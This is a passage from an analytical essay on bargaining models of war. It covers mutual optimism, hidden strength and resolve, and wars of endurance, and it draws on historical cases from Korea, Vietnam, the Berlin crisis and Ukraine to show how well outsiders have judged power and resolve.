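Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that this assumption lets one state impose peace on another. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war costs each of them 0.25, so fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to each. The available settlement gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. B would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules A can choose to negotiate and B must accept 0.2. Neither side is uncertain about anything in this example, so the peace cannot result from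 what they have inferred about each other. Slantchev and Tarar remark that, by this logic, the United States could have beaten the Iraqi insurgents by declining to fight them.

Fey and Ramsay also assumed that the settlement is the same however the states reach it. Slantchev and Tarar show that a tiny change to this assumption makes war possible again. If A gets even slightly better terms when B backs down first, and A is confident enough that B will back down, A stands firm, which sometimes leads to war.

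Slantchev and Tarar model mutual optimism as an ordinary ultimatum game. In the example with two types of B, A makes the risky demand only if it thinks the chance that B is strong is below 0.8, and B refuses only if it is strong. War therefore happens if and only if both sides are confident. Fey and Ramsay had objected that A is no longer confident once B has refused, so if the two governments had a hotline, A would call B and make a better offer. But as with second offers when costs were hidden, a weak B that expected the call would refuse too, so A would learn nothing from the refusal.

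With more than two types, A may also stay optimistic after a refusal. In Reed's model with total costs of 0.1, once B has refused 0.65, A knows that p is below 0.6. If A could make one more final demand, it would ask for 0.55, and two-thirds of the remaining types would refuse that too.

Fey and Ramsay replied in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011) that if either side can start a war, war can occur without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism can exist without leading to war. Reed's model contains an example of war without mutual optimism. If p is 0.55, A thinks before the bargaining that its chance of winning is 0.5, and B knows that its own chance is 0.45. These add up to only 0.95, but B still refuses the demand of 0.65 and the two states fight.

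Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as optimism. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic if it is confident enough to take the risk, while Fey and Ramsay judge optimism by what each side believes when the war begins. On the substantive question, Slantchev and Tarar have the better case, since a state that wants a war can usually start one. Fey and Ramsay's own threshold supports this, because it implies that hidden strength must sometimes lead to war if agreements are voluntary and war does little damage. But the dice game is still a good reason to doubt the simple story in which two governments go to war because each is encouraged by the strength of its own army.

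Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, argues that both sides can also stay optimistic because uncertainty about resolve keeps them from correcting their mistakes about power. A government may want to fight because it is strong or because it cares a great deal about the prize. If its rival cannot tell which, eagerness for war is only weak evidence of strength. When Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. In Debs's account, Russian officials had little confidence in their chances but preferred war because their resolve was high. The Germans therefore had less reason to take the mobilisation as bad news about the Russian army. They also could not have learned much from Russian predictions of victory, because a leader who goes to war for other reasons still has to encourage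 the troops.

### Different starting beliefs

In most of these models, the two states begin with the same beliefs and disagree only because each later learns something the other does not, so each can treat the other's confidence as evidence about who would win. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped the assumption of shared initial beliefs in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004). Two general staffs may have read the same reports and still disagree about whether tanks can break through a fortified line, because nobody has tried it with the latest weapons.

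Suppose A believes that p is 0.7 and B believes that it is 0.4, and war would cost each side 0.1. A will not settle for less than 0.6 and B will not settle for less than 0.5, so no peaceful division satisfies both. Each may know what the other believes and think it is wrong. In that case neither side has any secrets, so sharing information would not help. Battles can help because they provide new evidence that both sides have to take into account. In Smith and Stam's model, the war can end once the two estimates are close enough.

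Fearon would count most such cases as errors of reasoning. This seems too strict for new weapons or untested alliances, where there is little experience to reason from. Fey and Ramsay show that their 2007 result holds under some departures from common starting beliefs and under some errors, such as ignoring part of the evidence. It still depends on the assumption that war occurs only if both sides choose it.

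The distinction affects what better analysis could do. If B is hiding something, A needs to find it out, but if the two sides have different theories of how a war would go, they need a forecast they both trust. A forecast by one side's own staff may not persuade the other.

### Why a strong state may look weak

In Reed's model, a strong B would lose nothing by revealing its strength to A. The types that fight get only what war is worth to them, and A would offer them the same amount in a settlement if it knew p exactly. Only weak types gain from A's uncertainty. If a strong B could expect a settlement even slightly better than what war is worth to it, it would have a reason to reveal its strength.

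States often hide their strength. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) uses the case of China in the Korean War to explain why. In the autumn of 1950 the American government was deciding whether to send its forces into North Korea. China wanted to prevent this, but sent only vague warnings through a diplomatic channel that Washington distrusted. Meanwhile, China moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea. They hid by day, and officers had authority to shoot any man who moved when aircraft appeared. In late November the American command, believing it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", began an offensive that the Chinese defeated.

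If the Chinese had shown their troops, they might have stopped the Americans without a fight. But if the warning had failed, American aircraft could have attacked those troops before they reached the front. Slantchev argues that a strong state wants its rival to think it is strong while they are bargaining and weak once they are fighting, but it has to choose how to behave before it knows whether they will fight.

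In his model, B makes a demand, and if A refuses, A can pay for extra forces before the war. Suppose these cost A 0.1 and raise its chance of winning by 0.2 against a strong B but by only 0.05 against a weak one. They are worth buying only if the chance that B is strong is at least one-third. A strong B that makes a large demand reveals its strength, and A arms. A strong B can instead make the same modest demand as a weak B. If half of all Bs are strong, and strong ones make the modest demand half the time, then A will put the chance that a B making that demand is strong at exactly one-third. A gains nothing on balance by arming, and does not. The strong B demands less than it otherwise would, but if war comes it fights an unprepared enemy.

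When B is strong, it feigns weakness more often if extra forces are expensive for its rival, A, because A will then choose not to arm even if it sees only a moderate chance that B is weak. B feigns weakness less often if being caught unprepared would be worse for A. A would then arm as a precaution even if it thought B was probably weak, so B would have to make a very small demand to avoid alarming it.

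Slantchev concludes that a state's failure to take a costly step, such as mobilising in public, does not prove that it is weak. He also thinks democracies may be at a disadvantage in a crisis because they find it hard to conceal their resolve. The Korean case is discouraging for analysts who rely on public sources. The Americans saw that China was not mobilising its economy or preparing Beijing for air raids, and they drew a reasonable conclusion that was badly wrong.

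## Wars decided by endurance, where resolve becomes part of power

The models so far treat war as a single draw in which p determines who is likely to win and resolve affects only how much the fighting hurts. But many wars end because one side decides it has lost enough and gives up, even though its army could fight on. In such a war, resolve also helps determine who wins.

Suppose that A and B each lose one unit a month and that neither army can destroy the other. A will bear a loss of 10 units. B will bear either 6 or 14, with equal probability, and only B knows which. If B's limit is 6, it gives up after six months and A wins. If B's limit is 14, A gives up after ten months and B wins. Before the war, A's chance of winning is one half, but if A learned B's limit, that chance would become either 1 or 0.

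B is hiding how much it is willing to suffer, and that willingness affects what war is worth to A. The two states therefore have interdependent values, as they would if B were hiding part of its army. If each side loses the equivalent of 0.01 of the prize in each month of war, the payoffs are as follows.

| B's limit | Length of the war | Winner | Value of war to A | Value of war to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
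| 6 | 6 months | A | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| 14 | 10 months | B | −0.10 | 0.90 |

A will not accept less than the 0.42 it expects from war on average. The tolerant type of B needs at least 0.90, and a guaranteed peace would again have to give the other type as much. These minimums add up to 1.32, more than the whole prize, so no procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace. If an arbitrator divided the prize evenly, in line with A's average chance of winning, the tolerant B would rather fight. If A made an ultimatum, it would do best to demand the whole prize, which leads to war half the time.

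Peace can be guaranteed if war is costly enough. If war costs 0.03 a month, A needs only 0.26 and the tolerant B needs 0.70, so any fixed division that gives A between 0.26 and 0.30 would keep the peace. With hidden strength, too, the arbitrator could guarantee peace only if war was costly enough, whereas with hidden costs the arbitrator could always keep the peace.

This conclusion is an inference from the models, not one of Fey and Ramsay's theorems. Their reassuring result about hidden costs assumes both sides know p, and their result about hidden strength assumes both sides know the costs. B's limit affects both who wins and how long the two sides bear the costs of fighting, so neither theorem applies directly.

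In the example, cost tolerance is also distinct from c, the expected cost of war. The tolerant type of B expects to lose 0.10 and the other type only 0.06, because the tolerant type fights longer. An analyst who ranked the two types by c alone would conclude that the type that wins the war is less resolved.

Most wars probably depend on both military strength and endurance. Suppose there is an even chance that one army collapses before either side reaches the limit of the losses it will tolerate, and that A wins half of those wars. Learning B's limit would then move A's estimated chance of winning to 0.75 if B would give up first, or to 0.25 if A would. The more a war depends on who gives up first, the more A needs to know about B's tolerance to estimate its chance of winning.

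### Strong states that lost to weaker ones

Steven Rosen argued in *War Power and the Willingness to Suffer* (1972) that a side's power in war consists of its ability to harm the enemy and its willingness to be harmed, so a poorly armed state can make up for its weakness by accepting more losses.

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, tried to explain why the stronger side often has less resolve. France in Algeria and the United States in Vietnam had overwhelming conventional superiority and still lost. Mack argued that such a war is necessarily limited for an outside power because its own survival is not at stake. The war has to compete with the government's other aims for money, troops and political support, and the government can escalate only so far. If victory does not come quickly, opposition grows at home.

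If Mack is right, an outsider could learn a good deal about tolerance by comparing what each side has at stake. But unequal stakes cannot fully explain the outcomes, because large states have also won many small wars in which they had little to lose. Arreguin-Toft (2001) puts more weight on strategy, arguing that the weaker side does best when it answers a conventional attack with an indirect defence such as guerrilla warfare. The two arguments can be combined, since a guerrilla campaign prolongs the war and gives the stronger side time to lose patience.

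American leaders in the 1960s also reasoned from stakes, but applied the argument to their enemy. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, describes their strategy as a search for the level of punishment at which the Vietnamese Communists would give in. American leaders wanted to keep the North from taking over the South, not to overthrow the government in Hanoi. The North could therefore stop fighting and still keep its own state, which Germany and Japan could not have done in 1945. It seemed reasonable to expect the North to stop once the punishment became severe enough.

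American officials had precedents for hoping that the Vietnamese Communists would give up or settle. Guerrilla movements in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines had faded away once they had no prospect of winning. The Korean War had ended in a negotiated return to roughly the old boundary, and the Vietnamese Communists had accepted a partition in 1954. Some officials also thought the Soviet Union might press Hanoi to settle. At the end of 1965, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the chance of success by early 1967 at fifty-fifty.

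The United States did inflict enormous losses. Its official figures for 1965 to 1974 give 950,765 Communist battle deaths, compared with 46,498 American and 220,357 South Vietnamese. Mueller thought the Communist figure considerably too high. Officers had reason to exaggerate, and they sometimes counted bodies twice or included civilians. When Douglas Kinnard, a former officer, surveyed American generals who had held commands in the war, 61% said the body count was often inflated. But the Communists hid many of their dead, and the count missed many deaths from bombing and disease. In 1969 the North Vietnamese commander, General Giap, told an interviewer it was "quite exact" that he had lost half a million men.

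Mueller compared these losses with those in international wars of the previous century and a half. Even after allowing for exaggeration, he found that the Communists had accepted military losses almost without precedent relative to their population. He concluded that the Americans had made a reasonable mistake, because nearly any other state would have given in. Dean Rusk, a former secretary of state, said in 1971, "I personally underestimated the resistance and the determination of the North Vietnamese."

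Some of the error was about material power. According to *The War in Numbers* (2025), a chapter on the statistics of the Vietnam War, American estimates of Communist troop numbers were usually well below the true level, while body counts were inflated. Both errors would have made the enemy seem closer to exhaustion than it was. Some American commanders hoped to use up the North's supply of men of fighting age, but Defense Department analysts calculated that this was physically impossible. The North would therefore stop fighting only if its leaders chose to. The Americans had no direct evidence of when that would be, and better figures would not have provided it.

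The case also shows how hard it is to judge a government's tolerance for losses from its stakes in a war. An outsider could see that the northern state's survival was not in question, but its tolerance depended on how much its leaders valued unification. Mueller's comparison is strong evidence that the Communists' tolerance was unusual, so we can learn little from it about how often governments make mistakes this large.

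### War aims and the weaker side's tolerance

The political scientist Patricia Sullivan has the most systematic evidence on when tolerance for suffering matters. In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), she argued that it depends on whether the stronger state needs its enemy to comply. An army can seize territory or remove a government by brute force, whether or not the enemy agrees. But an enemy told to change its policy or stop supporting a rebellion can refuse for as long as it is willing to suffer. A strong state knows much more about its own firepower than about an opponent's tolerance, so it is more likely to underestimate what victory will require when it needs compliance.

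The University of Georgia's *Power play* describes Sullivan's study of all 122 wars and military interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union, Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker adversary. She placed each objective on a scale from brute force to coercion, and recorded whether the opponent was a state, a guerrilla force or a terrorist group and whether either side had an ally. Her model gave the right outcome in 80% of the conflicts. It put the Soviet Union's chance of success in Afghanistan at 7% and that of the United States in the 1991 Gulf War at 93%.

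Patricia L. Sullivan reported a similar pattern in a 2008 article, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's profile of her work. When brute force could achieve the objective, interventions by major powers averaged 15 months and 75% succeeded. When the objective depended on the target's compliance, they averaged 36 months and fewer than half succeeded.

The 80% is less impressive than it may seem, because the war aim alone predicts many outcomes. At the success rates in the 2008 article, someone who predicted success whenever brute force could achieve the war aim, and failure otherwise, would be right between half and three-quarters of the time. Sullivan's model does better, but it was explaining wars whose outcomes were already known.

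A more serious problem is that the study does not measure tolerance directly, but uses the war aim as a proxy for it. Aims that need compliance may be hard to achieve for other reasons, since they often require a long occupation or a local government that can survive without foreign troops. Governments also choose their aims and may change them during a war. A state that has quickly overthrown an enemy may then try to win over the population, and its chance of success depends on which of these counts as the objective. Sullivan accepts that poor strategy and a lack of resolve on the stronger side play a part. Her results are good evidence that the aim of a war affects how well superior force works, but weaker evidence that hidden tolerance is the reason.

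### What each side learns from fighting

What the two sides can learn from fighting depends on what they did not know beforehand.

In the endurance example, A can't learn B's limit from the results of battles, because B loses one unit a month whichever type it is. A can learn only from whether B is still fighting. Both types fight for the first six months, so A learns nothing in that time. If B fights on after that, A knows that B's limit is 14 and has no reason to suffer for another four months.

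A learns more slowly if B's limit could take many values. Suppose B's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 14 months. A starts with an even chance of outlasting B. If B is still fighting after eight months, its limit must be between 8 and 14, and A's chance has fallen to one-third. But A carries on, because fighting for at most two more months, at a cost of 0.02, gives it a one-in-three chance of the whole prize. A can therefore have good reason to keep fighting even as it grows more pessimistic each month.

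Battles are more informative when the uncertainty is about military strength. Suppose A would win 70% of its battles against a weak B but only 30% against a strong one, and initially thinks the two equally likely. After one victory, A should put the chance that B is weak at 70%. If A's victories exceed its defeats by two, the chance is 84%. If A would instead win 55% of its battles against a weak B and 45% against a strong one, the same two-battle lead would raise the chance only to 60%. B cannot easily fake these results, since a weak army that pretends to be strong will still tend to lose.

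A can also learn from B's answers to its offers. *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (Powell 2004) models war as a series of rounds, each with a risk that one side will collapse. A can make an offer between rounds, and it improves its offers as B refuses them. If A doesn't know B's cost of fighting, it learns only from the refusals, because the risk of collapse is the same whatever that cost is. If A doesn't know B's strength, it also learns from how the fighting goes.

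In the earlier ultimatum models, A learned nothing by making B wait, because all types of B were equally impatient. But a month of fighting hurts a reluctant B more than a resolved one. If A makes a moderate offer during a war, a reluctant B may accept it to avoid another month of losses, while a resolved B holds out for more.

In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2003) models a war in which two sides, A and B, make offers and fight a battle whenever they fail to agree. A does not know whether B is weak, moderately strong or very strong. If both sides care enough about the future, A begins with an offer that only the weak type accepts. After a battle, the moderate type makes a reasonable counteroffer, which A accepts. The very strong type makes a demand that it knows A will reject, because its willingness to fight another battle is the best proof of its strength.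 After the second battle, A offers terms that the very strong type accepts.

In this model, evidence from negotiations can conflict with evidence from battles. B may refuse an offer, which suggests that it is strong, and then lose the next battle. A considers both and demands more than it would have if B had won. This gives each side a reason to seek a victory just before talks. Slantchev still thinks that offers and refusals usually reveal more than battles do, because the confusion of war makes battles hard to interpret. He admits that his model strengthens this effect by requiring a state that rejects an offer to make one of its own. Real governments often avoid negotiating until an armistice, perhaps because a willingness to talk would reveal too much.

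His principle of convergence is that fighting stops being useful once neither side can learn much more from it. The two sides need to agree on how likely each outcome is, but not on who would eventually win. A government can therefore make peace without believing it is beaten, or start a war without expecting complete victory. A weak state, for example, may fight a short war to get better terms from an opponent that overestimates it.

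### Predictions about how long wars last

Slantchev's model implies that wars last longer when there is more uncertainty about strength. If the possible types of B are nearly equal in strength, a strong B gains too little from proving its strength to justify a battle, so the two sides settle immediately or soon after. If the types are very different, strong types fight to distinguish themselves from weak ones. Settlement also takes longer when there are more possible types. But with three types the war ends after at most two battles, which is hard to reconcile with wars that last for years.

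Powell's model also makes long wars hard to explain. Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, cites it for the point that rational governments should learn quickly from each other's offers and settle soon. He proposes that wars last because neither side can promise not to withdraw or revise an offer. A government that shows interest in a compromise may then face harsher terms, because it has revealed that it wants the war to end.

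In *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) find that hidden military capability can sustain a long war even if the two sides can exchange offers frequently. In their model, an ongoing war is more likely to end in a settlement early or late than in the middle. If cost tolerance works like hidden capability, as in the endurance example, wars of endurance might also be slow to settle, but nobody has shown that Fearon and Jin's result extends to them.

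*Slow to Learn*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, considers uncertainty about how much one side wants to conquer the other. In an ultimatum game, this has the same effect as uncertainty about who would win. But if the states can bargain while they fight, their beliefs no longer converge in the usual way, because states that differ in how much they want conquest do not always act differently. A government may therefore learn a great deal about an enemy's army without learning whether the enemy would settle for a province.

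These predictions are hard to test because a researcher would need to know how uncertain each government was before the war, but the evidence from outcomes is suggestive. Slantchev cites historical work by Paul Pillar showing that most wars end in a negotiated settlement and that the two sides' demands often converge without a decisive battle. The longer wars Sullivan studied were also the ones in which the weaker side's tolerance should have mattered most. However, researchers cannot infer the amount of uncertainty from a war's length, because Slantchev (2003) shows in *The Power to Hurt* that costly fighting can occur even between states that are fully informed about each other.

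### Whether the general results survive

Fey and Ramsay argue that their main results, which treat war as a single event that ends the dispute, also hold when war is modelled as a process. They classify a decisive military victory as war and every other ending as a peaceful settlement, even if several rounds of fighting come first. They then relax two assumptions. A settlement no longer has to divide the whole prize, because fighting may already have used some of it up, and the value of war may fall the longer the states fight. The results still hold because a state's behaviour depends on its type, so the hypothetical clerk can work out how long each type would have fought and what losses that would have caused.

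This is a good answer to the objection that real wars have more than one round, but a weaker one for wars of endurance. Under Fey and Ramsay's classification, a government that gives up after six months of heavy losses counts as having reached a peaceful settlement, because nobody has destroyed its army. Their result about hidden costs also requires both sides to know who would win if they fought to the end. In a war of endurance, the two sides may agree about that and still disagree about which will stop first.

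How far the result applies therefore depends on what sets B's limit. If B must stop after 6 months because its government would fall or its troops would mutiny, the limit is a fact about B, and A can treat it much like the size of B's army. But if B's leaders can decide in the sixth month to keep fighting until month 14, the limit depends partly on what they then believe about A, including how much longer they expect A to last.

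## How well power and resolve have been judged from outside

If B's breaking point depends partly on what its leaders come to believe, foreign analysts should find it harder to estimate than the size of B's army. The record broadly supports this, though outsiders have also made large mistakes about power. It is hard to compare the accuracy of the two kinds of judgement, because a war eventually tests forecasts of who would win but tests forecasts of how much a government would endure only if that government is pushed far enough.

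### Predicting disputes from public figures

Political scientists usually measure power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's shares of the world's population, city dwellers, steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending. To compare states A and B, they divide A's score by the sum of both scores. If A has 12% of the world's capability by this measure and B has 4%, A's capability ratio is 0.75. This ratio can be mistaken for p, the probability that A would win a war against B.

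Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, checked how well the ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. The ratio did barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which predicted about ten times better. Both measures use the same underlying data, so the whole gain came from combining public figures better. This suggests that better analysis of open data could improve estimates of power.

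The better measure also changed some conclusions about war. Carroll and Kenkel used it to repeat a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues. Contrary to the original, they found that conflict is always most likely when the state with the smaller share of the benefits has most of the power. Bargaining theory predicts this, because a state has the most reason to demand a change when its current share is far below what it could win by fighting. They also repeated 18 other analyses that took power into account, and the new measure usually improved the fit.

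A tenfold improvement can still leave most of the error in place when the starting point is close to zero. If the old ratio removed 1% of the error in random guessing, for example, a measure ten times better would remove only 10%. Some of the remaining error comes from factors that broad indices leave out. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that these indices work poorly for particular wars because the outcome also depends on doctrine, readiness, geography and the ability to move forces to the fighting. Its cases include the Russo-Japanese War, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

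But even a perfect measure of power might predict disputes badly. In the ultimatum game with hidden costs, where p was 0.6, A demanded 0.75 and B refused 37.5% of the time. If p were 0.3 and nothing else changed, A would demand only 0.45, and B would still refuse 37.5% of the time. Both sides can see the balance of power and A adjusts its demand to it, so the balance affects the terms but not how likely B is to refuse. A researcher who knew p exactly could predict the size of the demand, but would also need to know B's cost of war to predict whether B would accept it.

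The capability ratio has a poor record partly because governments have already taken visible power into account by the time a dispute begins, so that record does not prove that power is hard to judge. A general staff forecasting an actual war faces a different problem and has better information than steel output.

### What satellites changed

Reconnaissance satellites have made one part of that problem much easier. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) combined data on which countries had these satellites and data on disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, they argue that spying from space makes surprise attacks harder, and so makes it harder for most countries to invade others successfully. They also argue that it appears to have made the world more peaceful.

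A satellite can reduce the danger of war by narrowing the range of values that p, A's chance of winning, might have, and by changing p itself. If a surprise attack would raise p from 0.5 to 0.7 but B can see the attack coming, A loses the extra 0.2 and has less to gain from war. China hid an army in Korea in 1950, which would be much harder to do now.

The evidence for a pacifying effect is only suggestive. For much of the period, very few states had reconnaissance satellites, and the leading two, the United States and the Soviet Union, also had large nuclear arsenals and other good reasons to avoid a direct war. A statistical comparison can allow for some of these differences but probably not all.

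There is better evidence that satellites improved estimates of power. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence estimated that between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers could reach the United States. Until then, American officials had been badly wrong about a plain material fact, even though they watched the Soviet Union more closely than any other rival.

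Pictures of an army do not show what its government means to do with it. In 1973, Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian forces gathering along the Suez Canal but thought they were there for an exercise. Satellites did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, although Gartzke and Early point out that once the war began, they helped Ukrainian soldiers learn where Russia was preparing to strike.

### What people look at when they judge resolve

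Observers can't see resolve directly, so they infer it from other things. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, studied these inferences with a conjoint experiment. Researchers using this method ask people to judge imaginary cases whose features vary randomly and independently, so that they can work out how much each feature affects the judgement.

To judge a country's resolve, ordinary citizens relied heavily on its military capabilities, what it had at stake, the signals it sent and how it had acted in the past. They also judged democracies to be less resolved than autocracies, which fits poorly with the theory that democratic leaders make more credible threats because voters would punish them for backing down. A related study found that elite decision makers interpreted costly signals much as the public did and also thought democracies were less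 resolved.

The experiment shows how people judge resolve but not whether they are right, because the countries were imaginary. Its most useful finding here may be that people use capabilities as evidence of resolve. This is partly reasonable, since a strong state expects to lose less by fighting. But an analyst who underrates a country's army will also tend to underrate its resolve, and the two misjudgments will look like independent evidence for the same conclusion.

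Observers can disagree about what the same signal means. When Chinese forces crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait during exercises in August 2022, many foreign observers took this as proof that China was willing to use force over Taiwan, while others concluded that it was unwilling to follow its threats with real military action.

### Perceived resolve in the Berlin crisis

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) uses archival records to examine how the American government judged the resolve of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Between 1958 and 1963, Khrushchev repeatedly tried to force the Western powers out of West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany, and the Americans had to decide how far he was willing to go.

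Katagiri and Min collected more than 18,000 documents. About 4,000 State Department cables recorded what Soviet officials said in private, and nearly 11,000 transcripts from an American monitoring service recorded what they said in public. Another 3,700 White House documents showed what American leaders thought. The researchers read a sample from each collection and marked the passages that expressed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin or concern about it. They trained a statistical model on these examples and used it to classify the rest. They also used newspaper reports to list 91 hostile acts. In 81 of them, Soviet or East German forces stopped or detained Western convoys.

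They then estimated how the number of worried White House documents, which averaged about 2.5 a week, changed when the Soviets did or said something threatening. The table gives the estimated increase for each additional signal. The ranges cover estimates made with and without allowing for other influences, such as American elections. The statements are those of high-ranking officials.

| Soviet signal | Immediate increase | Long-run increase |
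|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
| Private threat | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Public threat | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

The estimates for public threats are too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if public threats were credible because of audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down.

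Katagiri and Min attribute the difference to noise. Leaders speaking in public address their citizens, allies and enemies at once, so their statements send mixed signals. In private they can address one listener. The model's ratings of public statements varied more than those of private ones, with variances of 0.029 and 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pattern also held during the five most dangerous months of 1961. Listeners also have limited attention. Of 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and November 1963, only 13 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin.

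Actions are hard to overlook but can still be misunderstood. In October 1973, the United States put its forces on high alert to show the Soviet Union that it was serious about the Middle East. Many Soviet leaders were puzzled and decided that President Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

Khrushchev did not face voters, so his public threats over Berlin are a poor test of a theory that depends on punishment at home. The Berlin results may also overstate the effect of private threats, because a White House document that simply repeated what Khrushchev had said in a private conversation could count as evidence of concern about his resolve.

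More importantly, the study measures whether signals influenced the White House, not whether the White House was right. Khrushchev gave the West two ultimatums. He withdrew the first after about six months, and the historian Vladislav Zubok judged from Soviet documents that he had largely improvised it. After the second, he never signed the separate peace treaty with East Germany that he had threatened to sign. In August 1961, a White House document recorded his private warning that the Soviet Union would certainly go to war if the West tried to force its way through to Berlin after such a treaty. Neither the treaty nor the attempt happened, so there is still no way to tell whether he meant it.

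Katagiri and Min add that American officials understood Soviet capabilities much better than Soviet resolve, because forces are tangible and easier to spy on. That seems right for most of the Cold War, though the missile estimates show it was less true when the Berlin crisis began.

### Research on the will to fight

An army's will to fight is narrower than a government's resolve, but resolve often depends on it. American intelligence has had particular trouble judging the will to fight. In June 2014, Iraqi army units in Mosul collapsed before a much smaller Islamic State force. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, compared the intelligence failure to Vietnam and called the will to fight "an imponderable".

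In work published in 2017, the psychologist Ángel Gómez, the anthropologist Scott Atran and their colleagues tried to measure resolve. They interviewed men who had fought on the front lines in Iraq, including Kurdish fighters, Iraqi soldiers, Sunni Arab militiamen and captured members of Islamic State, and then ran online studies of several thousand people in Spain. The people most willing to make serious sacrifices held values that they refused to trade for anything else, and felt that their identity had merged with that of a group that shared those values. Fighters also considered what they called spiritual strength more important than numbers or weapons.

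If this is right, an analyst who infers the will to fight from pay, equipment and the odds of victory will sometimes be badly wrong. However, the front-line samples were small, and most of the Spanish participants had never had to choose between fighting and running away. What people say about sacrifice is also an imperfect guide to what an army will do, because even brave soldiers may go home if nobody feeds them or if they think their commanders have fled.

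A count of soldiers can be misleading, as it was in Afghanistan. In July 2021, President Biden said that the Afghan government had 300,000 well-equipped troops against about 75,000 Taliban, and that a complete Taliban takeover was highly unlikely. Kabul fell on 15 August, after much of the army had surrendered or dispersed. Six months later, many of the same officials had to judge whether Ukrainians would fight.

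### Ukraine in 2022

Russia gathered more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then announced a withdrawal. It began a second build-up in the autumn, which American intelligence followed closely. In early December the *Washington Post* reported an official assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops, perhaps early in 2022. The assessment judged both the size of the force and its purpose well. The spring build-up had looked similar in overhead images, so the Americans must have been relying on other evidence too.

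It is less clear when Vladimir Putin decided to invade. William Burns, the director of the CIA, went to Moscow in early November 2021 to warn against an invasion. He said the following April that Putin had seemed to be leaning towards war in November, but did not seem to have made an irreversible decision. On 11 February 2022, the White House still said it did not know of a final decision. A week later, Biden said, "I'm convinced he's made the decision." Russia invaded on 24 February.

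The Ukrainian military later published captured Russian orders that it dated to 18 January. These would show that detailed plans existed by then, but an army can prepare a plan before its leader decides whether to carry it out. The public evidence fits both a firm decision in the autumn that Putin concealed and an inclination that became a decision only in February. If Putin decided only in February, no analyst could have discovered the decision in November.

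Some Western governments were wrong about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March that the Americans had been right to expect an attack. French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. The French therefore judged the war's cost more accurately than the Americans did, but Putin's intentions less accurately. They seem to have assumed that he saw the costs as they did. An analyst trying to predict a rival's choice needs to know what the rival believes about power. A more accurate estimate of power can even make the prediction worse if the rival doesn't share it.

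The United States misjudged what would happen after Russia invaded. In early February, Fox News reported that General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion. Russian airborne troops landed at an airfield just outside the city on the first day, but they could not hold it securely enough to bring in reinforcements. Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, stayed in the capital. By early April, Russia had withdrawn its forces from the area around Kyiv.

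In March, Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies had not done so well at predicting the problems Russia would have with its own military, an error about power. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted to an error about resolve. He said he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight because he thought they were less ready than they should have been, and that he had been wrong. His reasoning followed the habit that Kertzer and his colleagues found in their experiment, of treating a country's capabilities as evidence of its resolve.

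Public evidence about Ukrainian resolve was available. In December 2021, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked people what they would do if Russian troops entered their town or village. About a third said they would take up arms, and about a fifth said they would join in civil resistance. These answers would have been hard to weigh, since people may overestimate their courage before they are in danger. Still, in a country of roughly 40 million, even a minority of that third of adults would be a very large number of people for an occupying army to deal with.

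The two errors are hard to separate because an army that does not want to fight will usually lose. Suppose Russia had a 95% chance of winning quickly if Ukrainian resistance collapsed and a 40% chance if it did not. An analyst who put the chance of collapse at 80% would give Russia an 84% chance of a quick victory. If the chance of collapse was really 20%, the right figure would have been 51%. As this invented example shows, a mistake about will alone can produce a forecast that looks like a gross mistake about military strength.

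Putin appears to have made much the same mistake as the Americans. Russian troops advanced in long columns that were vulnerable to ambush, and many had learned only days or hours earlier that they were going to war. This makes more sense if the planners expected little resistance. So Russia judged Ukrainian resolve no better than the Americans did, even though it had far more at stake in getting the answer right and had spent years recruiting agents in Ukraine.

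### The war with Iran in 2026

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the balance of forces was much less uncertain. Public information was enough to show which side had the stronger air force, but people disagreed about how much loss each side would tolerate.

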